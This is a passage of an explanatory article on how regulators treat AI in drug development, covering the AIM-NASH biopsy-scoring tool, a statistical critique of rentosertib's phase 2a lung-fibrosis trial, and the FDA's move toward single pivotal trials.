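Most errors by the tool would still hurt only the sponsor. The software has no information about who received the drug, so its random mistakes affect both groups equally and hide real effects. The exception is a drug that changes how the tissue looks without healing it. Suppose a useless drug alters how scar tissue takes up the stain, and the tool scores fibrosis as improved in 37% of patients on the drug and 25% on placebo. With 300 patients per group, the drug would pass about 89% of the time, however well the sponsor randomised and blinded the trial.

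A pathologist might make the same mistake, but a panel of several is more likely to include someone who notices it. The EMA was reassured by the variety of drugs in the training and test slides. That variety is less reassuring for a drug with a new mechanism, so its sponsor could ask a panel to grade a random sample of slides without the tool.

The EMA also found gaps in the validation:

- Fewer than 1% of the slides in the main test had no fibrosis. The tool missed its target for telling the two lowest fibrosis stages from the rest.
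- Compared with pathologists, it was about 9 points better at recognising patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis and about 9 points worse at ruling out everyone else, so a trial that used it would enrol some patients who didn't belong.
- PathAI had not written down its pass mark before one early round of testing.
- All the validation data came from the United States.

### Re-scoring finished trials

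PathAI also ran the tool on biopsies from finished trials, without a pathologist. The conclusions about resmetirom stayed the same in its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective than before, and the benefit rose more steadily with dose. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the tool's grades showed a significant benefit, while the pathologist's did not.

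The EMA concluded that the changes went in both directions and gave no sign of systematic bias. That is fair, but the pegbelfermin result shows how a sponsor with both sets of grades could game the choice of method by reporting whichever set favoured its drug. The registered plan therefore has to specify how the biopsies will be graded, including the software version.

In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the tool's developers also found that its finer-grained scores predicted which patients with advanced fibrosis would get worse. That alone doesn't make the scores a valid surrogate endpoint.

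### The conditions of approval

The EMA's approval, called a qualification, lets sponsors use AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials to choose patients and to judge results. It covers only the current, locked version of the software, used on slides from one model of scanner. A major change may require a new qualification, and any company that relies on the tool must describe even minor changes when it applies to sell its drug. The EMA was also concerned that such a model can lose accuracy as scanners, laboratory methods and patients change, and noted that nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory way to manage this.

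The FDA qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, making it the first AI tool for drug development with this status. The FDA (2025) based its decision on the modest finding that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Sponsors can now use it for the approved purpose without another FDA review of the tool. PathAI first met with the FDA about the tool in January 2020, almost six years earlier, according to a timeline it gave the EMA.

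### European rules

In Europe, the EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI treats drug discovery as low risk, because a bad model mostly costs the sponsor money. But if results from a discovery model become part of the evidence for approval, the sponsor has to meet the standards for other laboratory and animal research, a condition that the FDA's draft leaves implicit. For a pivotal trial, the EMA expects the sponsor to lock the model before anyone sees the results, and it doesn't accept models that keep learning during the trial.

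On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. They include defining a clear context of use and matching the amount of testing to the risk. The law firm McGuireWoods calls the principles high-level and notes they are not formal guidance. They bring the agencies' vocabulary closer together but add little for sponsors beyond the FDA's draft guidance.

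The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a company uses only to search for molecules clearly fits the exemption. A biopsy-scoring tool sold to many sponsors is a harder case, because its output affects which patients enter a trial. The EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH doesn't settle the question, but it states that qualification doesn't replace any duties under the Act or the rules for medical devices. If PathAI sold the same software to hospitals for diagnosis, the software would clearly be a medical device and the research exemption would not apply.

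### AI in early trials

The FDA is also considering a pilot programme for AI in phase 1 and early phase 2 trials, and invited comments on 29 April 2026 (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information*, 2026). Sponsors in the pilot could use AI to select patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to continue with a drug (Hall Render, *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, 2026). The request creates no new legal duties. The comment period closed on 29 June, according to McGuireWoods' *Key FDA Updates*. Companies and academics asked the agency to explain its aims and set specific measures of success (Al-Faruque, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, 2026).

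Choosing those measures will be difficult. The FDA can easily measure how long a trial takes, but it can't easily tell whether a model was right to drop a drug, because nobody learns how an abandoned drug would have done. If the FDA measures only speed, a model that drops drugs at random could look like a success. A pilot could test the model's decisions by continuing a few of the drugs it would have dropped, but that would cost money and expose patients to drugs that look unpromising.

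### Does a drug's origin matter?

The argument for leaving discovery models unregulated is that the trial tests the drug. A drug should be judged by whether it works in a sound trial, however well or poorly the model that designed it was validated. The FDA has never reviewed the reasoning that led a chemist to a molecule. Most candidates fail before approval, so reviewing every discovery model would take a great deal of work and protect few patients.

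A sound trial whose endpoint reflects real benefit can show that a drug works, however the drug was discovered. The drug's origin still affects how to interpret a positive result, because the drug may have been unlikely to work from the start, or the model may have optimised for the marker the trial measures. The FDA can deal with both problems without inspecting the model. It can set a stricter limit on false positives, and it can ask the sponsor what the model was trained to improve and insist on a different endpoint.

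The argument is weaker when a sponsor offers the model's output as evidence. Under the FDA's June 2026 draft on effectiveness, evidence about how a drug works can help support a single pivotal trial. If a sponsor submitted its model's high score for the target as part of that evidence, the score would support a claim of effectiveness, and the seven steps would apply to it.

The score could also easily be counted twice. Suppose 5% of the drugs that a model selects work, so that one successful trial raises the chance for such a drug to about 65%. Suppose also that a high score is eight times as common among targets that matter as among those that don't. It would be wrong to multiply the odds by eight and raise the chance to 94%, because the model selected only high-scoring targets and the 5% already accounts for the score.

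Safety is the other weak point, because a trial large enough to show a benefit can be too small to reveal a rare harm. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a drug for a long-term, non-life-threatening condition before it is approved. If the drug severely injures the liver of one patient in 2,000, there is a 47% chance that none of the 1,500 will be affected. In a rare disease, a sponsor might have only 100 patients on the drug, which leaves a 37% chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 100. McGuireWoods notes that, in its draft, the FDA tells sponsors to plan their safety data separately for this reason.

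When a drug resembles older ones, doctors know which side effects to look for, which partly makes up for small patient numbers. Zasocitinib has this advantage because an older TYK2 drug is already in use. But a generative model may propose a molecule with no close relatives, for a protein that no approved drug targets. Chemists working without AI sometimes do the same, so the FDA should ask for more safety data when a molecule or target is new, whether or not AI proposed it.

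Sponsors may also want to use a model's safety predictions in place of some animal tests. The FDA published a draft on alternatives to traditional testing methods in March 2026, and its AI draft covers models used for this purpose. But the sponsor may already have used the same model to choose the drug. Suppose 30% of a company's candidate molecules would damage the liver, and its model flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the safe ones. If the company drops every flagged molecule, the harmful share falls to about 9%. All the remaining molecules have a clean result from the model, so that result can't help the FDA tell the harmful ones from the safe ones. The FDA would need a test that played no part in choosing the molecule.

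## Reading a positive early trial: rentosertib in lung fibrosis

Regulators don't plan to review the models that produced rentosertib, so the case for the drug depends on its results in patients. So far, the evidence comes mostly from one small trial in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out more air than at the start, while patients on placebo could breathe out slightly less. This is a good result for a first trial in patients, but it could be due to chance, and other drugs for the disease have looked about as good at this stage and then failed.

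### The disease and the breathing test

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), scar tissue builds up in the lungs for unknown reasons and makes them stiff. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to Insilico Medicine's July announcement of the phase 3 trial (2026). Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but do not stop it.

Doctors track IPF by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the most air a patient can blow out in one breath. Stiff lungs hold less air, so FVC falls as the scarring spreads. In a recent trial of a newer drug, nerandomilast, patients started with an average FVC of about 2,840 ml, and those on placebo lost about 184 ml over a year.

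The FDA approved nintedanib and pirfenidone in 2014, and nerandomilast in 2025, mainly because they slowed the loss of FVC. Patients who lose FVC quickly tend to die sooner, and in pooled trials, fewer patients died on pirfenidone than on placebo. That difference is some evidence that slowing the loss helps people live longer, though single trials have generally been too small to show it.

FVC is noisy over short periods. It depends on how hard the patient blows, and the usual testing standard accepts two blows that differ by up to 150 ml. At 184 ml a year, a patient on placebo loses only about 42 ml in 12 weeks. Averaging over many patients reduces the noise, but the rentosertib trial had at most 18 per group.

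### How the models chose TNIK and the molecule

PandaOmics, Insilico's target-finding software, used measurements of scarred tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and a search of papers and patents, and it favoured proteins linked to ageing. Its developers trained the model on data up to a fixed date and had it predict targets from that date onward, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. They then filtered for novel candidates that a small molecule could block.

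TNIK ranked first among the kinases, a family of enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. Researchers had studied it for years as a cancer target, so the new idea was to block it in IPF. Its rank depended on the filters as well as the biology, since a company that wants a patentable target will screen out some of the better-understood ones.

The design of the molecule started from the shape of TNIK's hinge, a strip of the enzyme where many kinase drugs attach. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with the hinge and had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that Insilico went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. The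 compound reduced scarring in several organs in animals and was tolerable in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people.

Ren and colleagues also write that earlier IPF targets have failed to yield effective treatments. Many of those targets had good animal data too. The animal results make TNIK a more plausible target, but the prior probability that targeting it will work is still fairly low.

### The phase 2a trial

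Insilico's 12-week, double-blind trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. A computer assigned 17 to placebo and 18 each to rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, and 60 mg once a day. According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*, patients could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone if their treatment had been stable for more than eight weeks. About half did.

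The primary endpoint was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment. This was 12 of 17 on placebo, 13 of 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of 18 on each of the two higher doses. Insilico says the trial met its safety objective. But with groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference between the top dose and placebo runs from about 15 percentage points lower on the drug to about 40 points higher. A trial can therefore meet such an endpoint without showing that the drug works, or even that it is very safe.

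FVC was a secondary endpoint. *AI Meets IPF*, written by Insilico's own scientists, reports an average gain of 98.4 ml on 60 mg once a day, with a 95% interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The placebo group lost an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml.

### Comparing the drug with placebo

The 98.4 ml improvement at the top dose is measured against the same patients' results 12 weeks earlier. Although its interval excludes zero, that does not show that the drug beat placebo. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review article, mistakenly describes it as a statistically significant improvement "versus placebo". The drug's effect is the difference between the top-dose and placebo groups, and *AI Meets IPF* gives no interval or p-value for that difference.

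A reader can estimate both from the published figures. For groups of this size, dividing half the width of each interval by about 2.1 gives the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves an average.

Standard error, top dose = 87.5 ÷ 2.11 = 41.5 ml

Standard error, placebo = 95.9 ÷ 2.12 = 45.2 ml

Standard error of the gap = √(41.5² + 45.2²) = 61 ml

Gap = 98.4 − (−20.3) = 119 ml

The gap is 1.93 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Dividing the half-widths by 1.96, the multiplier for large groups, gives a p-value of about 0.07 instead. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly −6 to +244 ml. These figures are approximate, and an analysis that adjusted for each patient's starting FVC could give somewhat different results.

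The one-sided p-value, which counts only errors in the drug's favour, is a little over 0.03, above the usual limit of 0.025. It also doesn't account for the trial having tested three doses. If none of the doses worked, the best-performing one would beat placebo by 119 ml or more in roughly 8% of such trials.

The size of the gap is another reason for caution. A drug that completely stopped the decline would produce a gap of only about 42 ml in 12 weeks. To reach 119 ml, rentosertib would have to restore lung capacity, which neither nintedanib nor pirfenidone does. Either the drug does something new or part of the gap is due to chance.

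*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the 98.4 ml gain exceeds the smallest difference that matters to patients, roughly 80 ml. That comparison ignores the placebo group. The estimated difference between the drug and placebo groups is also above 80 ml, but its confidence interval includes many smaller values.

### One placebo patient

The placebo result changed between the first announcement and the journal article. In November 2024 Insilico reported an average loss of 62.3 ml on placebo, according to BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row*. The *Nature Medicine* article published the following June reported a loss of 20.3 ml. The top-dose result stayed at +98.4 ml, so the difference from placebo shrank from about 161 ml to 119 ml.

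A single patient is a likely explanation for the difference. *AI Meets IPF* describes an analysis that left out two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, because their FVC had differed by more than 600 ml between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An average loss of 20.3 ml across the 17 placebo patients is a total loss of about 345 ml. If 16 of them lost an average of 62.3 ml, or about 997 ml in total, the seventeenth must have gained about 650 ml. That gain is close to the size of the FVC discrepancy, which suggests that the 2024 figure left out the placebo patient, although neither source confirms it.

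If so, whether the trial looks convincing depends on that patient. Without them, the placebo results would vary much less, and the p-value would fall from about 0.06 to below 0.01.

There is a decent argument for leaving the patient out, because a person with IPF is very unlikely to gain 650 ml on placebo, and an inaccurate baseline measurement would explain the gain. Both of the conflicting measurements came before treatment, so a rule excluding such patients would be fair if Insilico had written it before anyone saw results by group. To its credit, the company reported the less favorable figure in its later announcements.

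The change also affects the claim that more drug meant more benefit. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI Based IPF Candidate* reported in 2024 that FVC had improved on every dose. In the later results, patients on the lowest dose lost an average of 27.0 ml, slightly more than those on placebo. The trial also tested only two daily totals, because 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day add up to the same amount.

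### Patients who left, and liver problems

On the top dose, 12 of 18 patients (67%) completed the trial, compared with 15 of 17 (88%) on placebo. One analysis in *AI Meets IPF* filled in missing FVC values by assuming that patients who left would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. This assumption is generous, since patients may have left because the drug made them ill.

Suppose the 98.4 ml gain is the average for only the 12 patients who finished, and the six who left did only as well as the placebo group. The average for all 18 would then be about 59 ml, and the gap with placebo would shrink from 119 ml to 79 ml. If the six did worse than placebo, it would shrink further.

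Patients who stopped treatment did so most often because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea. Nintedanib can cause both, and pirfenidone can also affect the liver, so it is hard to say how much rentosertib contributed in patients who were also taking one of these drugs. That uncertainty matters because doctors would often add rentosertib to existing treatment.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) lists three serious adverse events on placebo, seven on 60 mg once a day, and two and four on the other two regimens. Even if each event happened to a different patient, a pill with no effect would produce a split of seven to three or worse against placebo about 16% of the time. The pattern is a reason to watch serious adverse events closely in the next trial. Published accounts also disagree about the events that doctors blamed on the drug. AJMC reports them in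 11.1% of the top-dose group, or two patients, while *TechBio 3.0* reports none.

Diarrhoea can also break the blinding, and patients who guess they are on the drug may blow harder. Nobody knows whether this happened, but an extra 40 ml per patient would account for a third of the gap.

### Subgroups and blood proteins

Patients who took no other IPF drug show most clearly what rentosertib does alone. *AI Meets IPF* reports a similar pattern with and without standard drugs, with FVC rising on the top dose and falling on placebo. But each subgroup has only about nine patients per treatment group, so the difference between the top dose and placebo is uncertain by about 180 ml in either direction. Insilico's own scientists say these subgroups need to be studied in larger trials.

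The trial team also measured proteins in patients' blood. COL1A1, a protein involved in making the collagen in scars, fell most in patients on the top dose, and patients whose COL1A1 fell further tended to gain more FVC. This fits the idea that blocking TNIK reduces scarring, but the support is weaker than it seems because the team examined many proteins and published results for only some of them.

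*AI Meets IPF* suggests that COL1A1 could help predict who will respond. But the reported link is between two changes that happened over the same 12 weeks, so doctors can't use it to decide whom to treat. They would need a marker they could measure before the first dose.

### How Insilico describes the result

The company's wording has varied. Carol Satler, its vice president of clinical development, said the results suggested a role in "disease regression" (AJMC, 2024). A rise in FVC can't establish regression on its own, because FVC might also rise if inflammation eased or patients tried harder on the breathing test. Lung scans or tissue samples showing less scarring would be better evidence.

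In July 2026 Satler was more careful, describing a "lung-function signal" and saying that phase 3 would determine whether it leads to a meaningful benefit. That is a fair reading of the data. In the same announcement, the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, called the programme a testament to AI's ability to create truly novel therapeutics. Rentosertib's target and molecule are new, but the phase 3 trial will test whether it works as a therapy.

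### Why small trials overestimate

The winner's curse applies to early trials as well as to molecules, because companies continue only with the drugs whose trials look good. Suppose a drug's true gap over placebo is 40 ml at 12 weeks, enough to nearly halt the decline. In a trial like Insilico's, luck typically moves the observed gap by about 61 ml in either direction. If the company goes ahead only when the observed gap exceeds 100 ml, it will do so about 16% of the time, and the average gap in those trials will be about 132 ml, more than three times the true one.

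Several IPF drugs have followed this course.

| Drug | Phase 2 | FVC result in phase 2 | Phase 3 | FVC result in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | Lost 129 ml, against 308 ml on placebo | 356 patients, 48 weeks | Lost 260 ml, against 330 ml on placebo; not significant |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 patients, 28 weeks | Lost 2.5 points of predicted FVC, against 4.8 on placebo | 664 patients, 52 weeks | Lost 236 ml, against 215 ml on placebo |
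| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | Gained 8 ml, against a loss of 87 ml on placebo | 1,306 patients in two trials, stopped early | Higher dose 23 ml and 3 ml a year better than placebo; neither significant |
| Nerandomilast | 147 patients, 12 weeks | 62 ml to 88 ml better than placebo | 1,177 patients, 52 weeks | Higher dose lost 115 ml, against 184 ml on placebo; significant |
| Rentosertib | 71 patients, 12 weeks | Top dose gained 98 ml, against a loss of 20 ml on placebo | 320 patients, 52 weeks | Under way |

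Zinpentraxin alfa's phase 2 results are given as percentages of predicted FVC, the amount a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would breathe out. One percentage point is about 36 ml for a typical patient, so the drug's advantage was about 84 ml. Richeldi and colleagues reported the pamrevlumab phase 2 trial in 2020, and Raghu and colleagues reported the zinpentraxin alfa trial in 2018. Both results were statistically significant, which makes them stronger evidence than rentosertib's, and both trials lasted at least twice as long.

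Pamrevlumab's advantage shrank from 178 ml to 70 ml, which might still be a small real effect, and zinpentraxin alfa's disappeared. Ziritaxestat is the closest match to rentosertib. Its phase 2 trial also lasted 12 weeks and showed a gain on the drug and a loss on placebo, but only six patients were on placebo. In its two phase 3 trials, more patients died on the drug than on placebo, and the sponsor stopped both.

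Nerandomilast shows that phase 3 can confirm a 12-week result. AJMC (2025) reports that the drug significantly slowed the decline in lung function in a phase 3 trial across 36 countries. Its phase 2 trial was twice the size of rentosertib's and concentrated on one dose, so its estimate was less noisy. These four drugs don't give a reliable failure rate, because many others have gone through IPF trials, but they show that a gap of 80 to 180 ml in phase 2 doesn't guarantee success in phase 3.

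The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the rentosertib trial should raise confidence in the drug. A gap of 119 ml is about three times as likely with a drug that stops the decline as with a useless one, and the ratio is lower after adjusting for the fact that the trial tested three doses. If one in ten drugs like this worked, the trial would raise the probability that rentosertib works from 10% to at most about 24%.

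### What the phase 3 trial can settle

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase 3 trial had received a dose. The randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Its primary endpoint is the annual rate of FVC decline.

This design addresses several doubts about phase 2a. FVC is now the primary endpoint, so nobody can promote it from a secondary endpoint afterward. A year of measurements shows whether the early gain lasts, and estimating the rate of decline from several visits reduces the effect of one bad measurement. With more than four times as many patients, a single person is much less likely to swing the result. If the trial succeeds, a drug that started at 24% would rise to about 90%.

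Whether 320 patients are enough depends on how good the drug is. Yearly changes in FVC vary between patients by about 275 ml, judging by the nerandomilast trial. If Insilico splits its patients evenly between drug and placebo, the chances of success are roughly these:

| True slowing of FVC loss over a year | Chance that the trial succeeds |
|---|---|
| 119 ml, the gap seen in phase 2a | 97% |
| 100 ml | 90% |
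| 69 ml, as with nerandomilast | 61% |
| 40 ml | 26% |

The trial is large enough if the phase 2a result was accurate, but the earlier drugs give good reason to doubt that. A drug as good as nerandomilast, which the FDA approved, would fail in a trial this size about four times in ten. Insilico would need about 670 patients to have a 90% chance of success with such a drug. A narrow failure would therefore not prove that blocking TNIK is useless, and a positive result would probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

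Some doubts will remain even after a clear success. If 160 patients take the drug, there is a 45% chance that none of them will have a severe liver injury that affects one person in 200. The trial is also too small to show whether patients live longer. If 7% of the placebo group died within the year, that would be about 11 people, and a drug that prevented a third of deaths would save about four. A comparison with placebo will not show whether doctors should choose rentosertib over nerandomilast.

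### Would the results hold for American patients?

Insilico's scientists think the trial's results would hold outside China. *AI Meets IPF* compares the Chinese patients' scans and clinical data with those of PROFILE, a British group of IPF patients, and calls the two groups similar. A sponsored article in Drug Discovery News says the comparison suggests that the positive results "will be replicated" in larger and different populations. That doesn't follow, because the comparison can't show that the effect is real. Similar patients are only a reason to expect that a real effect in China would also appear elsewhere.

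*Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* compares the 196 Americans in the nerandomilast trial with all 1,177 patients. The Americans were older (73 years against 70) and heavier (84 kg against 77 kg), and more of them used supplemental oxygen (37% against 21%). Only 1% were Asian, against 31% of the whole trial.

About 84% of the Americans were taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, compared with about half of the patients in Insilico's phase 2a trial. Taken with either drug, rentosertib might add less benefit or cause more liver trouble. Weight could also matter. If Chinese patients averaged 68 kg, a fixed dose would give an 84 kg American about 19% less drug per kilogram. But Ren and colleagues report comparable levels of the drug in the body in two phase 1 trials, one of them in China, which makes a large difference between populations less likely.

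The FDA can approve a drug on foreign data alone, but the results have to apply to American patients and medical practice, and the agency has to be able to check the data. In 2022 it turned down sintilimab, a lung-cancer drug whose main trial had run only in China, and asked for a trial in a more varied population. A sponsor seeking American approval for rentosertib should expect to be asked whether its results apply to American patients.

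Insilico has a separate phase 2a study in the United States, planned for 60 patients with similar doses and duration. It was still enrolling when the Chinese results came out in 2025, and no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The July announcement of phase 3 cites only the Chinese trial as evidence on lung function. The American study will be too small to settle whether the drug works, since its estimate will be about as uncertain as the Chinese one. But it would be the first test of the phase 2a finding in new patients, and a difference near zero between drug and placebo would be a bad sign.

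## One pivotal trial or two

If rentosertib's phase 3 trial succeeds, Insilico will have one pivotal trial to show a regulator. For decades the FDA normally wanted a second, so that a useless drug couldn't reach the market on the strength of one lucky or flawed trial. In 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial would become the norm. The change matters most for drugs that were unlikely to work in the first place.

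### How the rule changed

The 1962 law called for adequate and well-controlled "investigations", and the FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress let the agency accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, and a 1998 guidance gave examples. The FDA recounts this history in the notice for its June 2026 draft. The 2019 draft discussed when a single trial could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two. The 2026 draft omits that passage, so a sponsor with one trial must supply confirmatory evidence however large the trial is.

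Single-trial approvals were common long before 2026. Downing and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2014 that about 37% of the uses for which the FDA approved new drugs between 2005 and 2012 rested on one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 on, the most common number of supporting studies per approval was one, though that doesn't mean most approvals had only one.

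In February 2026 Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, and Makary, then head of the agency, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) compared their excitement to that of Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, which first appeared as a journal article.

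The draft guidance followed in June. It presents one trial and several trials as alternatives and doesn't use the word "default", but Arnold & Porter thinks it could still mean the FDA has to justify any request for a second trial. Comments closed on 22 September, and on 3 December Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still described the document as a draft. A sponsor planning a trial today has a 1997 law that permits one trial and a statement of intent from Prasad and Makary, who have both left their posts, but no final guidance.

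Under the draft, a sponsor can reach approval with one trial in two ways. It can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials of related drugs or in related diseases. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase evidence. Such a trial would typically have:

- a broad set of patients, including enough Americans
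- an endpoint that matters, such as death or irreversible harm
- a large effect and a small p-value
- supportive results on other endpoints and in the main subgroups
- few missing data

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial would struggle to qualify, because it enrols only in China and measures breathing instead of survival.

Several public comments asked for more detail or objected to the whole approach. The consumer group CSPI (2026) thanked the agency for a draft that clarifies the single-trial route "in part". Arnold & Porter suggested that companies ask what "highly persuasive" means in each field of medicine, how many American patients are enough, and when the FDA would want a threshold other than 2.5%. Many of these arguments go back to a 2023 draft on confirmatory evidence. The National Center for Health Research, which takes no money from companies whose products it studies, opposed that draft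 in *NCHR Comments On FDA’s Draft Guidance Regarding the Confirmatory Evidence* (2023).

### The European position

European regulators have never had a formal two-trial rule. The EMA's *Points to Consider on Application with 1. Meta-analyses; 2. One Pivotal Study* (2001) requires at least one controlled study with compelling and clinically relevant results. If a sponsor submits only one, that study must be "exceptionally compelling", usually with much stronger statistical evidence than p < 0.05, and no single hospital may dominate the result.

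The same document lists reasons to plan more than one study, including an unknown mechanism of action, a new pharmacological principle, limited phase 1 and phase 2 data, and a field where convincing early results have not been confirmed. A drug like rentosertib meets at least the last three. The EMA also won't let a sponsor make up for mixed results by pooling a positive study with an inconclusive one after the fact.

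European regulators have often accepted a single pivotal trial. *Nearly Half of Recent EU Approvals Based on a Single Pivotal Study* (Mezher, 2017) describes an analysis by two employees of the drug maker Lundbeck, who found that 45% of EU authorisations from 2012 to 2016 rested on one pivotal trial. The share was 79% for rare-disease uses and 33% for the rest. Only 11% of lung and airway drugs, and no drugs for the nervous system, were authorised on one. Clinical Supply Leader reports that the EMA's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company that wants to sell worldwide may therefore still need a second trial.

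### What a second trial adds

A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary give the same figures.

One trial can match this if the sponsor accepts a stricter threshold, a one-sided p-value below 0.000625. The number of patients needed is proportional to the square of a sum. One part is how many standard errors from zero the result has to be, and the other, for 90% power, is 1.28:

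Usual threshold: (1.96 + 1.28)² = 10.5

Strict threshold: (3.23 + 1.28)² = 20.3

The strict trial needs about 1.9 times as many patients (20.3 ÷ 10.5), which for the rash pill means about 420 per group instead of 217. The table applies three designs to 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 50 work.

| Design | Patients per group, in total | Useless drugs that pass (of 950) | Working drugs that pass (of 50) | False share of successes |
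|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2.5% | 217 | 24 | 45 | 35% |
| Two trials, each at 2.5% | 434 | 0.6 | 40.5 | 1.4% |
| One trial at 0.0625% | 420 | 0.6 | 45 | 1.3% |

If chance were the only concern, one large trial would be the better choice. Two trials with 90% power each have an 81% chance of both succeeding, so an effective drug would fail to win both about one time in five. One trial with the same 434 patients per group and the strict threshold has about 91% power.

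The comparison changes if the sponsor runs the trials one after the other. Only the 69 drugs that pass the first trial go on to a second, which adds about 7% to the total number of patients across all 1,000 programmes. Making every first trial large enough for the strict threshold adds about 94%, mostly patients in trials of drugs that don't work. Stopping hopeless trials early would avoid some of that increase. Running the trials in sequence takes longer, often by years, which is why sponsors tend to run their two trials side by side.

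### Biases that a larger trial repeats

The figure of 6 in 10,000 is correct only if luck is the only way a useless drug can succeed. If unblinded doctors rate a useless rash pill so leniently that it seems to clear the rash in 40% of patients instead of 30%, it passes an ordinary trial about 59% of the time, the large trial with the strict threshold about 43% of the time, and two identical ordinary trials about 35% of the time. All three rates are hundreds of times higher than 6 in 10,000.

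Suppose instead that in the second trial, outside raters score photographs without knowing who took the pill. The lenient doctors can still skew the first trial's result, but the pill has only a 2.5% chance of passing the second, so its chance of passing both falls to about 1.5%.

The FDA says in its draft that two identical trials, like a single trial, are vulnerable to any flaw in their design, whereas two different trials are less likely to share a hidden flaw. Different trials also answer more questions. The agency's examples are a diabetes drug tested first in patients on diet and exercise alone and then in patients already taking two or three other drugs, and a drug that relieves symptoms in one trial and extends life among sicker patients in another.

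A second trial can add little evidence when it nearly copies the first. Both phase 3 trials in the MDMA programme succeeded, but blinding failed in both, and a third trial of the same kind would probably have succeeded too.

### When the same sponsor runs both trials

Two trials from one company usually share a design and the staff who write the protocols and train the doctors. The same contractor may also hold the treatment codes and clean the data for both. If the same software scores the biopsies or scans in both trials, a drug that causes falsely good scores in one will do so in the other. The two trials can therefore share an error even if everyone involved is honest.

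A sponsor can also choose which two trials to present. If it runs five trials of a useless drug and applies once any two succeed, the chance of at least two successes is about 59 in 10,000. That is more than nine times the chance that two trials planned in advance would both succeed. Five trials is a realistic number, since the antidepressants that Turner and colleagues studied averaged about six each.

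Failed trials should count as evidence, though they don't prove that a drug is useless, since a working drug tested at 50% power will fail half the time. In its draft, the FDA says it intends to weigh all relevant trials. It warns that a trial precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect can undermine the successful ones unless there is a compelling explanation for the difference. Registration helps because it lets outsiders see how many trials the sponsor started.

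A sponsor running its own second trial can make it more independent by hiring a different contractor, using other hospitals, choosing a different comparison treatment or endpoint, and having a separate team analyse the data. A publicly funded trial is more independent still, because the people running it don't profit if the drug succeeds. CAST, which showed that the heart-rhythm drugs increased deaths, was publicly funded.

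### Second trials that overturned the first

| Drug and condition | First trial | Second trial | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesnarinone, heart failure | 477 patients; 62% fewer deaths over six months | 3,833 patients; 22.9% died, against 18.9% on placebo | Never reached the US market |
| Drotrecogin alfa (Xigris), severe sepsis | 1,690 patients; 24.7% died, against 30.8% on placebo | 1,697 patients; 26.4% died, against 24.2% on placebo | FDA approved it on the first trial in 2001; Eli Lilly withdrew it in 2011 |
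| Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena), preterm birth | 463 women; 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo | 1,708 women; 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo | FDA approved it on the first trial in 2011 and withdrew approval in 2023 |
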